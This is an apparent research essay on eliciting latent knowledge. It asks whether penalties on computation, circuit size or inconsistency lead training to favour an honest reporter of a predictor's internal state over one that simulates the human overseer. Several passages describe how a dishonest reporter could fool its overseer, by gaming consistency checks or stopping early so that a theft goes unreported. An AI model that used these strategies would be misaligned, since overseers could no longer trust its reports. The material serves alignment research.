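Training on correct labels can also penalise honesty. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that if an operator thinks of a trick that fools the predictor, the direct translator loses marks for reporting what the predictor believes.

This is more likely when the overseer has much more computation than the predictor. Suppose again that the predictor can search for a 30-bit key, and that the overseer didn't write the note but has 45,000 times as much computation. The overseer can then search for keys of up to about 45 bits. For notes with keys between 31 and 45 bits, the overseer can work out which locker to name and the predictor can't. An honest reporter can only guess, and the overseer marks almost all of its guesses wrong.

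Whether this favours the simulator depends on how accurate it can be with less computation than the overseer uses. Suppose the predictor doesn't search for 31-bit keys because the search would improve its forecast too little to justify the computation. A simulator that tries a billion of the two billion keys finds the right one half the time. If 1% of 100,000 training questions are of this kind, the translator gets almost 1,000 of them wrong and the simulator about 500, so the simulator's accuracy is half a percentage point higher. The strength of the time penalty determines whether that gain outweighs the extra computation. With 128-bit keys the problem disappears, because the simulator does no better than the translator.

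*A problem and three ideas*, a forum post about honest answers, suggests comparing answers in pairs and judging them only when one is clearly better. That helps when labels are doubtful, but an overseer who has just looked inside an empty vault is sure that the diamond is gone, and the predictor may still not know it.

It is safer to keep only the questions whose answers the predictor's internal state probably contains. The forecast provides some evidence of whether it contains an answer. In the locker example, a predictor that hasn't decoded the note should give each direction a probability of about 50%. If it gives left 99% and the courier does turn left, it has probably decoded the note.

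The same check works for camera tampering but needs care, because a predictor that modeled neither the theft nor the tampering would also forecast normal footage. The check would be more informative if the thief walked directly in front of the camera, because normal footage would then be hard to forecast without modeling the tampering.

### Simulating ever-better overseers

Several entrants in the prize contest proposed a series of overseers, each more careful than the last. H(1) might be a person who watches the footage once, H(2) a person with a day to investigate, and H(3) a person with AI help. The designers train the reporter on labels from H(1) up to H(N) and hope that it learns to report the truth, which the series would eventually reach.

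The reporter could instead learn to simulate some overseer H(M) beyond the end of the series, one that gets every training question right but still misses some kinds of tampering. The Alignment Research Center points out that if simulating H(M) is simpler and faster than translating the predictor's state, nothing in training favours the translator.

The designers could tag each label with its overseer's number and require the reporter to reproduce the earlier overseers' mistakes. A reporter that simulated only H(M) would then do badly because it wouldn't make H(1)'s mistakes. But the simplest way to meet this requirement might be to learn how the labels depend on the number. If someone then asked the reporter for the answer of overseer 1,000, who could not have existed in training, its answer might have little to do with the truth.

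Many other entrants proposed using AI assistants to improve the labels. The Alignment Research Center replied that its human simulator already represents the limit of that process, in which AI helps people train another AI, which helps them train the next one. It accepted that such an overseer might be too slow or too complex to simulate, or might even answer every question correctly. Establishing either would require a new argument for why the simulation is complex and how designers can make that complexity matter for predicting the training labels. Describing how much work the assistants did would not be enough, because a result can take many steps to produce and still be easy to predict, as with a sum that takes 999,999 additions.

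### Checking answers across many inputs

Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising a reporter for answers that are plausible individually but inconsistent with each other. An overseer might compare two nearly identical cases, one where tampering is obvious and one where it is invisible. A reporter that describes tampering only in the obvious case is probably simulating the overseer.

A winning entry in the prize contest used a series of such cases. A thief puts a screen in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames and never appears to move. The translator's answers for the ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same. The simulator's answer is that the diamond is gone for the first nine attempts, then abruptly changes to safe for the tenth.

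To penalise such jumps, the designers need to know which cases are nearly the same. The distance between the predictor's activations can be a poor measure of this. The Alignment Research Center describes a predictor that represents the world as a list of sentences. Inserting the word "not" into a sentence reverses its meaning while barely changing the activations, so an honest translator's answers would jump too.

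Other checks look for correlations that make no sense. Christiano and colleagues suppose that a thief will take the diamond unless the vault stops him, and that some action sequences include a step, X, that looks harmless but helps to corrupt the camera. When X is present, the predictor assigns a probability of 49% to tampering and 1% to a successful defence of the diamond, so the diamond looks safe in about half of these cases. The overseer can notice X but doesn't know what it does, and would assign 1% to each outcome.

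The simulator starts from the predictor's footage, so it has to account for the diamond looking safe half the time. In the overseer's net, tampering and a successful defence are equally good explanations, and each makes the other unnecessary. The simulator therefore reports tampering in 25% of cases and a safe diamond in another 25%, and almost never reports both. If the two were independent, they would occur together in about 6% of cases. The translator reports tampering in 49% of cases and a safe diamond in 1%, with an overlap of about 0.5%, as independence would predict. An overseer could notice the simulator's pattern without finding out what X does, although noticing X might take a lot of work.

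These checks could make simulation take more computation because the reporter answers each case without knowing which other cases the overseer will compare it with. Christiano and colleagues draw an analogy with a result about "provers", powerful but untrustworthy systems that try to convince a weaker checker of something. A single prover can work out the most convincing reply using a reasonable amount of memory. Two provers that can't communicate must each give answers that fit whatever the checker asks the other. In general, they can't work out how to do this for a false story even in exponential time, so honesty is the best policy for a much wider range of problems.

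The analogy is encouraging but loose, because the checker in the theorem follows exact rules, and nobody has written such rules for an overseer's sense of what is plausible. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some dishonest way to look consistent always exists, since otherwise the checks alone would establish the truth. They also suspect that a reporter could sometimes find it quickly, because looking consistent depends mostly on the overseer's model, which doesn't grow with the predictor.

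A reporter might cheat by starting from the simulator's answers, looking for pairs that will be suspiciously correlated, and adjusting them to counteract the correlation. It could even look more consistent than the translator, because the overseer's expectations contain systematic errors that the translator doesn't share.

To adjust in the right direction, the reporter needs information about where the overseer's model is wrong. Running the predictor on many other cases could provide this information but would take a great deal of compute. A model of intermediate size might find most of the same errors with less. In the example from Christiano and colleagues, the overseer's model has size N, the intermediate model 2N, and the predictor 10^12 × N.

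Suppose the computation needed to run a model is proportional to its size. If translation takes 0.1% of the predictor's computation, that is 10^9 × N, enough to run the intermediate model 500 million times. Even if translation takes only 0.00001%, as with a linear probe on a large language model, that is still enough for 50,000 runs. In both cases, a cheating reporter that needs a few thousand runs uses less computation than the translator.

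A reader objected that an intermediate model of size 2N would miss most of what a predictor of size 10^12 × N knows. If the checks included enough attacks that only the predictor understood, the cheating reporter would fail them and the translator would pass. The reply was that a vastly larger model might not predict vastly better, and that the most suspicious correlations come from the overseer's largest errors, which the intermediate model would probably notice. Both positions are guesses about how knowledge grows with size. The reader added that a reporter might use the intermediate model only where it understood everything relevant and translate everywhere else, which would be acceptable.

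Christiano and colleagues describe their case against consistency checks as far from watertight and think some check might still give the translator a large advantage. Hubinger and Kate Woolverton expected less from the checks because they thought a reporter could simulate people on the questions people can answer and invent a consistent world for the rest, choosing whichever world was simplest or fastest to work out. They still expected the checks to help somewhat, because inventing that world is extra work that the translator doesn't have to do.

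## Whether training selects the cheaper way of answering

The ordinary training loss has no penalty for computation. Even where translation takes less computation than simulation, for training to select translation, developers have to add such a penalty and gradient descent has to find the reporter that scores best under the new loss.

### Charging a neural network for computation

Christiano and colleagues give pseudocode for the time penalty that measures the reporter's running time with a clock and weights it by λ = 0.1. They add that in practice developers would calculate the amount of computation from the network's architecture and the input, because gradient descent can work with that figure.

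The penalty has no effect unless the reporter's parameters control how long it runs, and in an ordinary network they don't. A language model with a billion parameters does about two billion operations per token whether it is translating, simulating or guessing, so every reporter would receive the same penalty.

The forum post *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* lists several ways around this. Developers can start with a small network and enlarge it until it is accurate enough. They can penalize the average number of active units per question. Or they can let the network answer after any layer and penalize the number of layers it uses.

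These methods penalize different things, and the choice between them affects the mixed reporter, which simulates on easy questions and translates on hard ones. Its low computation figure was an average over all questions. If the penalty covers every part of the network, used or not, the mixed reporter is penalized for both methods and the pure translator has the lower penalty, though only by 0.1% with the earlier figures. The post also reports an argument for penalizing average computation. Paul Colognese, who has written on speed penalties, points out that a limit on the maximum leaves spare computation on easy questions, which a deceptive system could use for other purposes.

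### Charging for the predictor's computation too

The forecast footage is the last thing the predictor computes. A simulator needs it, while a translator can often read what it needs from earlier steps. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider a penalty that also covers the predictor's work:

total loss = error in the answers + λ × (reporter's computation + predictor's computation up to the values the reporter reads)

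Both charges are necessary. If only the predictor's work counted, the reporter could read the raw inputs and redo that work itself for free.

Suppose the predictor works through an hour of events in order. A thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera at minute 10 and takes the diamond at minute 20, and the screen rips at minute 50. The translator can answer once the predictor reaches minute 20, but the simulator can't determine whether the overseer will see a clue until the predictor reaches minute 50.

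This penalty also weakens the argument about a fixed overseer and a growing predictor. The simulator's own work stays constant, but the penalty also counts nearly all of the predictor's work against it, and that work grows.

The counterexample is that it can become clear what the overseer will believe before it becomes clear what is true. Suppose a competent thief alters the camera at minute 10 so that it will always show a diamond, and will steal the real one only if nobody can notice. At minute 10 it is already clear that the overseer will think the diamond is there, even though the theft is still uncertain. A reporter can save computation by stopping as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be there or that the overseer will think so. When each further step of the predictor takes a lot of computation, even a long search for such a conclusion can be worthwhile.

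Training can reward this rule even if every label is correct. Suppose the thief alters the camera at minute 10 but gives up at minute 40. "Still there" is then the correct answer, and a reporter with the rule gives it 30 minutes sooner than one that waits to see what happens to the diamond. After training, the same rule would hide a successful theft.

### Lookup tables and the weight on length

Hubinger objects that a strong enough time penalty selects a lookup table. Finding one entry among a billion in such a table takes about 30 yes-or-no steps, while the translator in the earlier examples takes 10^9 operations.

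In the discussion of *Musings on the Speed Prior*, a reader replied that lookup tables are not always fastest. Checking whether a binary number is odd only requires reading its last digit, while the depth of a lookup circuit grows with the size of the table. Hubinger answered that realistic tasks take longer than a lookup. The reader also suggested counting the time signals take to cross a physical table. Lookup time would then grow with the cube root of the number of entries, which is still only about a thousand steps for a billion entries.

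A table fails on the first new question, so developers would catch it by holding back some easy questions for testing. A simulator would pass that test. To avoid tables, developers can add a charge for description length, but the translator may then lose because it takes longer to describe than the simulator. Let the combined penalty be

penalty = length in bits + μ × operations per question

where μ sets the price of an operation. With invented figures, the candidates might be:

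| Reporter | Length (bits) | Operations per question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Table of 100,000 answers | 100,000 | 17 |
| Simulator | 2,000 | 10^12 |
| Translator | 10,000 | 10^9 |
| Simulator with a shortcut | 3,000 | 10^9 |

Without the last row, the translator has the lowest penalty for any μ between about 8 × 10^-9 and 9 × 10^-5. Below that range the simulator has the lowest penalty because it is short, and above it the table does because it is fast. If the translator took a million bits, it would not have the lowest penalty at any μ, since the table would be both shorter and faster. Collecting ten million labels would lengthen the table but not the simulator, and the translator would again have the lowest penalty for μ between about 10^-6 and 9 × 10^-3.

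The last row shows what Hubinger considers the argument's main weakness. The translator saves 99.9% of the simulator's computation for 8,000 extra bits, but the shortcut saves just as much for 1,000, so the shortcut scores better than the translator at every μ. For training to select the translator, translation has to reduce loss and computation by more per added bit than any alternative. Hubinger had found many terms that help the translator more than the simulator, but none that worked without also preferring short descriptions. He concludes that none of these terms is a full solution if translators can be arbitrarily long.

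Even when a good range for μ exists, developers can't find it by trial and error. They can use held-back questions to detect the table, but not to tell the simulator from the translator, because both correctly answer every question that the developers can check.

### Circuit size

Hubinger's best reply to the problem of choosing μ is to count logic gates, the basic components of a circuit. A circuit for the earlier Game of Life run needs gates for each of the trillion cell updates, however short the program is, and a circuit for the table of a million towns needs gates to hold every entry, however fast a lookup is. Circuit size therefore increases with the length of both the computation and the description, without requiring a choice of μ. Hubinger knows of no particular reason why this balance would favour the translator, and no strong reason why it wouldn't.

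Another of his objections comes from double descent, in which error on new data first falls as networks get larger, then rises to a peak at about the size where they can just fit all the training data, and then falls again. Selecting the smallest network that fits would select one at this peak. Hubinger responds by penalizing depth, the longest chain of steps from input to output, because networks with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well.

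Accepting that reply means giving up circuit size, and with it the answer to the problem of choosing μ. Depth also doesn't measure how much work is done in parallel. A translator could check 10^13 variables at once and combine the results in about 43 steps, but a simulator could check 10^13 combinations of its own variables in much the same way.

Hubinger raises a further difficulty for every penalty of this kind. Instead of containing a fixed method, a reporter might search for one each time it gets a question. The fastest search probably settles on whichever method is easiest to find, which tends to be a simple one, rather than looking for the fastest. The preference for speed would therefore not carry over to the method that produces the answer.

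### Circuit distillation

Hubinger and Woolverton combined circuit size with another idea from the 2021 report, that a translator is specific to one predictor. A translator might establish that a diamond is present by testing whether variables 38 and 187 are equal, so its answers become meaningless if someone rearranges the variables. A simulator only has to locate the footage and the actions, so it works with many more predictors.

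Christiano and colleagues suggested rewarding reporters that work with few predictors. They also found that a simulator can get this reward by memorising what the right predictor looks like and answering nonsense when it is paired with any other.

Hubinger and Woolverton's version measures everything in gates. Write c(X) for the number of gates in X. Among reporters that give the right training answers and pass a consistency check, the cost of a reporter is approximately

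cost = c(reporter) + c(predictor) − c(smallest predictor with which the reporter still gives the right training answers)

The last two terms measure how much of the predictor the reporter leaves unexplained. The translator does almost none of the work of finding answers, so it seems to need the whole predictor. The last two terms then cancel, leaving c(translator). The simulator needs only the predictor's model of how people think, so it pays for everything else in the predictor. The translator therefore costs less if

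c(translator) < c(simulator) + c(non-human part of the predictor)

When only circuit size counted, training selected the translator if c(translator) < c(simulator). Suppose the simulator has 10^12 gates and the predictor has 10^13, of which 10^10 model people. Under the new condition, the size limit for the translator rises from 10^12 gates to about 1.1 × 10^13.

The condition still fails if the translator is much larger than the predictor and simulator combined. This matters little in practice, because such a translator would also make the finished system exceed its running-time limit.

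A translator smaller than the predictor raises a different problem. The smallest predictor that works with it may be a fake one, which works out what the overseer would say and writes matching values into the variables that the translator reads. The fake contains the human model, the simulator and a circuit that writes the values, so the condition becomes

c(translator) < 2 × c(simulator) + c(writing circuit)

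The translator always wins if writing the values takes about as many gates as reading them, as Hubinger and Woolverton assume. But writing could take far fewer gates. A translator may have to check 100 million points to find a diamond, while a fake predictor can put the diamond at the same point every time. If the writing circuit is tiny, the translator can have only about twice as many gates as the simulator and still win, which is a small improvement over comparing circuit size alone.

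A simulator could also get around the proposal by testing whether it has the right predictor. Checking gate by gate doesn't help, because each gate checked adds one gate to the reporter and one to the smallest predictor that works with it. A test that identified the whole predictor from a small part of it would be a threat, because the translator's advantage would shrink to the size of the test. Hubinger and Woolverton think such a test would be hard to build but can't rule it out. They also leave open how to implement the proposal, which would involve searching for smaller predictors as well as for a reporter.

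### Experiments on efficient circuits

The best-known evidence that training can replace one accurate method with a more economical one comes from grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later learns a method that works on new data. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They used weight decay, which charges for large parameters:

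total loss = error in the answers + α × ½ × (sum of the squared parameters)

"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" uses "circuit" for any mechanism inside a network, and calls a circuit efficient if it produces confident answers with small parameters. A memorising circuit needs larger parameters as it stores more sums, while a circuit that has learned to add does not. The adding circuit is therefore more efficient above some critical number of training sums. The network learns it more slowly, so it memorises first, and weight decay then shifts strength from the memorising circuit to the adding one.

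This account predicts that a network that has learned to add can go back to memorising. Varma and colleagues took networks that could already add and trained them further on fewer sums. When the number of sums was below the critical number, the networks returned to memorising, and their accuracy on other sums fell from 100% to nearly zero. The strength of the weight decay did not affect the final accuracy. Near the critical number, at least 6 of 200 runs ended with a mixture of the two circuits and middling accuracy.

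So given enough training, even a weak preference can determine which of two methods a network ends up using when both fit the data equally well. But the preference here was for small parameters, and both circuits ran inside the same network, which did the same number of operations either way.

Parameter size is probably only part of the explanation, and later work disputes how large a part. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) produced grokking without weight decay, while the parameters kept growing. Varma and colleagues had acknowledged that this can happen, and suspected that gradient descent has an effect similar to weight decay's. By contrast, *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five networks of equal width all grokked at about the same parameter size, even though changing one component made the process take almost seven times as long. However, *The Weight Norm Sets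 the Grokking Timescale* (2026) cites an experiment in which a sparse network generalised faster than a dense one whose parameters had the same overall size.

Even when an efficient method is available, whether training finds it also depends on the learning rule. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks trained with standard gradient methods learned to add. Networks trained with some other rules, including one that uses only the sign of each gradient, fitted the training sums but stayed near zero accuracy on new ones for 15,000 passes through the data.

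*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) gives the more worrying result for the choice between simulator and translator. It treats learning as compression and tests this theory on partly synthetic data. As the amount of data grew, networks moved from simple shortcuts to more complex features only when the better predictions justified the added complexity. With perfect labels, the translator predicts the labels no better than the simulator does, so if the simulator is shorter, more data of the same kind would never justify a switch to the translator.

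Some theory links training to circuit size. In *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, Jacot (2025) studied residual networks, in which each layer adds to the output of the one before. He proved that for functions that are hard enough to approximate, minimising a certain weighted sum of the parameters gives a circuit with at most the square of the smallest possible number of gates. If the translator were the smallest circuit, with 10^9 gates, this bound would allow circuits of up to 10^18 gates, including a simulator with 10^12. Jacot's measure also differs from ordinary weight decay, and he leaves a proof that gradient descent approximately minimises circuit size to future work.

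By contrast, *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that minimising the ordinary size of the parameters strongly favours short programs. If standard training has this preference, it favours the simulator whenever the simulator is a shorter program than the translator.

### Penalties on the length of reasoning

Language models that reason in writing use more computation the more they write, so a charge per token is a rough time penalty. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a common form:

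reward = 1 − γ × (number of tokens) for a right answer, and 0 for a wrong one

The factor γ has to be small, or the model gains more reward by writing less than by being right. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) gives an example with a similar reward, which subtracted 0.005 per token for right and wrong answers alike. After 50 training steps, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had cut its average answer to school mathematics problems from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, while its accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. By the formula, its average reward rose from about 0.15 to 0.21, even though it lost about a third of its right answers.

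More selective penalties work better. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates how much each step contributes to the right answer and mainly penalizes the least useful steps. This shortened reasoning by 56.3% on average and raised accuracy by 4.3%. In *TRiMS* (2026), training towards the shortest sufficient reasoning cut the number of steps on competition problems from 125 to 51 with no loss of accuracy. It mostly removed repeated backtracking and hesitation.

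These models mostly cut unnecessary computation from the method they already had. A simulator under a time penalty could do the same, which is the kind of low-compute shortcut that Hubinger worries about.

There is a little evidence of changes in method. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) reports that after training aimed at efficient reasoning, the share of steps spent checking results rose from 5.3% to 8.1%, and the share spent working backwards from the goal rose from almost nothing to 1%. The paper cautions that these figures don't establish what caused the change.

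A penalty per token also misses computation that isn't written out as tokens. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) found that a length penalty shortened the output of a 7-billion-parameter model much more than that of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The larger model does more computation per token, so some of its reasoning may have shifted inside the network, where the penalty doesn't apply. To avoid this, a time penalty on a reporter would have to cover all of the reporter's computation.

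None of these experiments involved two methods that agree on every training question but differ on the questions that matter. They show that models respond to a penalty on computation, but not that a penalty would turn a model that simulates the overseer into one that translates the predictor's internal state.

### Translation as one ingredient

Christiano and colleagues would be happy if the reporter with the lowest loss under the penalty used translation somewhere inside it, even if its answers were sometimes false. The reporter that stops early in the camera example may be like this. It needs translation to recognise quickly that a diamond is gone, but its second rule, about what the overseer will believe, makes it dishonest.

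This aim is much easier to meet. In the mixed-reporter example, translating only the hard questions saved computation even when they were so rare that pure translation used more computation than pure simulation. Translation therefore only has to save computation when added to simulation, provided that the reporter can tell which questions are hard.

The developers would still have to extract the translator. If they knew the dishonest rule, they could build it into the system themselves and train only the rest. Since that rule works best when combined with translation, training would produce a translator, and the developers could then delete the rule and keep the translator.

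In general they won't know the rules in advance. Christiano and colleagues suggest using imitative generalization here too. People with AI help would try to minimise the penalised loss, as the reporter does, while training searched for the information that helped them most. That information might include a dictionary from the predictor's variables to their own, and various tricks. They would then use it to answer truthfully. For this to work, the search must be as good at finding useful information as gradient descent is at finding a reporter, and must put that information in a form people can use, which may take more computation. Christiano and colleagues consider it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that better penalties could force a typical bad reporter to rely on translation in the first place.

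If they had to handle a powerful system at short notice, they would train many reporters with different penalties and distrust any plan if even one reporter reported tampering, so the developers wouldn't need to know the right μ. In the earlier example without the shortcut, trying every power of ten would put four reporters in the range where training favors the translator. This safeguard would fail if training rewarded reporters for raising alarms or disagreeing with each other, because they could then raise alarms without translating anything.

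## What happens when predictor and overseer both grow during training

A time penalty that favours the translator today may favour the simulator after the next round of development, because developers keep enlarging their predictors and the AI assistants that help the overseer keep improving. Over many rounds, the outcome depends mainly on whether the computation needed for translation or for simulation grows faster.

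### Three growth rates

Nobody has measured how fast these costs rise, so the following model is only an illustration. Suppose that translation cost T and the overseer's computation O each grow as a power of the predictor's size P, and that the cheapest simulation S grows as a power of O:

T ∝ P^a

O ∝ P^b

S ∝ O^g

S then grows as P^(bg), so for a large enough predictor translation costs less than simulation if

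a < b × g

and more if a is greater than bg. If the two are equal, neither method gains on the other.

The exponent g measures how much of the overseer's extra work a simulator has to match. If g = 1, doubling the overseer's computation doubles the simulator's, and if g = 0, the simulator's stays the same, as when a formula replaces a long sum. A value near 0.5 can arise when the overseer works inefficiently. Suppose the overseer checks a list of a million door codes for duplicates by comparing every pair, which takes about 500 billion comparisons. A simulator that sorts the list first needs only about 20 million, because sorting puts identical codes next to each other. Doubling the length of the list quadruples the overseer's work but only slightly more than doubles the simulator's.

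The table shows what happens in three cases when the predictor becomes ten times larger and a = 1:

| Case | b | g | Translation cost | Simulation cost | Cheaper in the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed overseer | 0 | Any | × 10 | × 1 | Simulation |
| Growing overseer, no shortcuts | 1.5 | 1 | × 10 | × 32 | Translation |
| Growing overseer, shortcuts | 1.5 | 0.5 | × 10 | × 5.6 | Simulation |

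In the last row, the overseer's computation grows faster than the predictor, but simulation still ends up taking less computation than translation because 0.75 is less than 1. Developers who tracked only the work that went into each label would think they were making progress.

However, the two costs may not become equal until P is very large. Suppose simulation costs 1,000 times as much as translation when P is 10^9. With a fixed overseer, the costs are equal when P reaches 10^12. With the growing overseer and shortcuts, the ratio falls by a factor of only 1.8 for each tenfold increase in P, so the costs aren't equal until P reaches about 10^21.

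A lower value of a would also change the result. The compute needed to run a linear probe that reads every layer of a language model grows roughly as P^(2/3). If the compute for a general reporter grew at that rate, translation would need less compute than simulation even with the shortcuts, since 0.67 is less than 0.75. The difference is small, and probes for familiar concepts are weak evidence about a general reporter.

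If the exponent a is greater than 1, translation eventually takes more computation than the predictor, and the finished system becomes too slow to use. If the predictor has worked out the answer, the translator's advantage in the second row eventually stops growing because of the ceiling on S described earlier. This is harmless because a reporter at that ceiling repeats the predictor's inference and then translates, which makes it honest.

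### How the label budget sets the overseer's growth

The value of b depends partly on how developers spend their computation. Under the labelling budget described earlier, each label gets 6ePD/N operations, where e is the share of training computation set aside for labels, D is the number of training tokens and N is the number of labels. Suppose developers increase D in proportion to P and keep e fixed. If N also stays fixed, the overseer's computation per label grows as P², while the predictor's computation on a case grows only as P, so the ratio of the overseer's computation to the predictor's rises. If N has to grow in proportion to P, the ratio stays constant.

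Starting from 100,000 labels, 15 trillion training tokens and a ratio of 4,500, a tenfold larger predictor gives:

| Training tokens | Labels | Overseer's computation relative to the predictor's | b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 trillion | 100,000 | 45,000 | 2 |
| 150 trillion | 1 million | 4,500 | 1 |
| 15 trillion | 1 million | 450 | 0 |

The earlier cases use b = 1.5, which falls between the first two rows. This value applies if the number of labels grows as the square root of P.

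A constant ratio may be good enough. With b = 1, translation eventually takes less compute than simulation if a is less than g. If a and g are both 1, whichever method takes less compute at the start continues to do so.

The last row is more worrying because the overseer is fixed again. If developers run out of new training data but need more labels for each larger predictor, the computation per label doesn't grow. Three more tenfold increases in P would reduce the ratio from 450 to 0.45.

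It isn't clear whether larger predictors need more labels. Wu and Wei's probes needed fewer, but Christiano and colleagues fear that a more complicated translation takes more data to learn. If they're right, N will rise as translation gets harder, and a and b are not independent.

### Training a sequence of reporters

In the model so far, developers train each predictor's reporter from scratch. They could instead start from the reporter for the previous, slightly smaller predictor. Derek Shiller, Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas, and Oam Patel submitted versions of this idea to the Alignment Research Center's prize contest.

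The developers would train a series of increasingly complex predictors, M₁ to M_N, and a reporter for each, R₁ to R_N. They would penalise the complexity of each change from one reporter to the next, rather than the complexity of R_N as a whole. If M₁ is simple enough, translating its internal state may be the simplest or fastest way to answer questions, so R₁ has a good chance of being honest. If each predictor is similar to the one before, adapting the translator may then always be easier than replacing it with a simulator of the overseer.

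Suppose the simulator takes 2,000 bits to specify, and the translator takes 1,000 bits for the first predictor and 10,000 for the last. A penalty on the total length of the last reporter would favour the simulator by 8,000 bits. But suppose the developers reach the last predictor in 90 equal steps, and the penalty applies only to the bits added at each step. Updating the translator then takes 100 bits per step, while switching to the simulator requires 2,000, so the penalty favours the translator at every step.

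A penalty on changing the reporter as the predictor grows protects an honest reporter, but it also keeps a reporter dishonest once it has switched to simulating the overseer. The simulation needs the footage, the actions and the forecast, which change little from one predictor to the next, so the reporter needs almost no further changes.

Small training steps also don't reduce running time. The translator for the last predictor performs the same number of operations per question whether training reached that predictor in one step or in 90. If the developers combine the penalty on change with a time penalty of one bit per million operations, a simulator that uses 2 billion fewer operations per question lowers the time penalty by 2,000 bits, which is enough to offset the change penalty for the switch. Small steps can therefore delay a switch to simulation, but a time penalty will eventually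 force one if translation keeps requiring more computation relative to simulation.

### When the predictor finds a new way to model the world

The Alignment Research Center's counterexample, which doesn't depend on running time, is that a predictor may acquire a fundamentally different way of making forecasts (a "new mode of prediction"), and there may be no series of small steps from the old mode to the new one.

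The two such modes in the earlier Game of Life example are tracking individual cells, as the predictor did, and tracking objects, as the people did. A predictor that has always tracked cells could start computing a second forecast from objects and average the two, with a weight of 1% on the new one. Its output would hardly change, and the weight could then rise smoothly to 99%.

The honest reporter can't change as smoothly, because it needs a whole new translator to report what the new mode represents, even while the mode has little influence on the forecast. If this translator takes 5,000 bits and adding a simulator takes 2,000, a penalty on complexity favours adding the simulator for the new mode and keeping the old translator for everything else.

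In the vault, the predictor might at first track only solid objects and later add a mode that forecasts the footage from patterns of activity in the building's electronics. If a thief carries the diamond past the camera, the object mode represents the theft and the reporter translates it. If the theft depends on corrupted camera memory, only the electronics mode may represent what happened, and the reporter gives the answer the overseer would give. Simulating the overseer is a problem in the new mode because the predictor acquires a mode when it improves forecasts that the old one made badly, so the facts it represents are more likely than most to be unknown to the overseer.

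One objection is that a predictor with two modes would tend to combine them. It might track objects across most of the grid and convert them into cells to compute an important region in detail. The predictor would then contain a translator between the modes, and the reporter could use it to turn the new representation into the old one, which the reporter can already translate into human terms.

The Center replies that the counterexample concerns cases where translation is more complex than either mode. In such cases, one can easily suppose that the predictor would improve its forecasts more by putting the same number of bits into the new mode than into translation, until the new mode replaces the old one. This assumption is enough for a worst-case argument, but it could easily be false for a real predictor. Translating between modes is most valuable when each is good at different things,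 which would probably be true for a while after a predictor acquired a new mode.

The proposal resembles a view that the Center says is common among optimistic machine learning researchers, that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because preserving honesty takes only small updates. The counterexample limits how much developers can infer from an early test. A reporter that was honest when the predictor had one mode can keep passing the same test after the predictor acquires another, because it still uses the old translator for the old questions. To catch the change, developers would have to notice the new mode and find questions that depend on it. They would also need a way to learn the answers without relying on the overseer's usual observations, since a reporter that simulates the overseer correctly answers the questions those observations can settle.

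An early honest reporter is still useful because it translates part of the predictor's knowledge, and developers can compare its answers with those of later reporters wherever the old mode still applies.

### When the reporter can reuse the predictor's model of people

As a predictor grows during training, it also learns more about people, and a human simulator can reuse that knowledge. Saying what people would say may therefore be simpler for such a system than learning another translation from its knowledge into human language, according to a summary of *A problem and three ideas*.

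In the growth-rate model, this reuse can make b and g irrelevant. If the predictor has already computed what the overseer will conclude about a case, perhaps because the forecast footage includes the overseer discussing it, the reporter only has to read off that conclusion, no matter how long the overseer spent reaching it.

However, the predictor can only save the reporter work that it has already done. An overseer who uses 4,500 times the predictor's computation does far more reasoning than the predictor could do on one case. The predictor may have a good model of a guard who glances at a screen, but that guard would get the hardest training questions wrong. To reproduce the labels of an overseer with AI help, the reporter would still need a shortcut or much more computation. This is a good reason to let the overseer's computation grow with the predictor and to keep the overseer's conclusions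 out of the predictor's training data.

Training the predictor and reporter together creates another problem, because the time penalty covers only computation that the predictor hasn't already done. If training can change the predictor to improve the reporter's answers, it can move the simulation into the predictor, where the penalty doesn't apply. Developers could prevent this by freezing the predictor before they train the reporter, or by applying the penalty to the predictor's computation too.

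Christiano and colleagues suggest training some reporters on data held out from the predictor, so that the predictor is less certain of what the human evaluators can do. They don't treat reuse of the predictor's model of people as the main problem, though, because a reporter can also build its own. If the reporter's own model is simpler than a translator, training could still favour it even when access to the predictor's model is blocked.

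One proposal for favoring the translator relies on reuse. It rewards a reporter for carrying information about the predictor, so that the predictor needs fewer parameters of its own. A predictor that contains people is harder to describe, but the added information doesn't favor the translator, because the simulator describes how people answer questions just as fully. The translator's advantage comes only from the rest of the predictor, as it would if the predictor contained no people.

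A contest entry tried to make joint training reward honesty. The predictor would stop partway through its work, and the reporter would translate its state into the overseer's concepts. A second AI system, skilled at reasoning in those concepts, would continue from there, and the reporter would translate the results back for the predictor to use. An honest translation could save the predictor a lot of computation, but a simulator would be useless because the predictor would already have done all the work needed to produce the simulator's description.

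The Alignment Research Center found a dishonest way to save even more computation. The reporter could describe an invented world in which a computer runs exactly the calculation the predictor needs, and everything that happens next depends on the output. The second system would then work on that calculation, so the description would be useful to the predictor but would have almost nothing to do with the vault.

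### Students that outgrow a fixed supervisor

The most relevant experiments train students of increasing size on the labels of the same weak supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) did this with models from the GPT-4 family that differed in compute by many orders of magnitude. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors, even though they had more capacity to copy, training rewarded copying, and the researchers didn't stop training early. The trend was especially strong on examples the supervisor got wrong.

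The fixed-overseer argument would suggest the opposite trend, since a larger predictor should be more likely to simulate the same overseer. But that argument assumes a penalty on computation, and the students were trained without one. The result shows that imitation can be hard to learn even for a model large enough to do it, which gives honest answers a different advantage from the one a time penalty would give.

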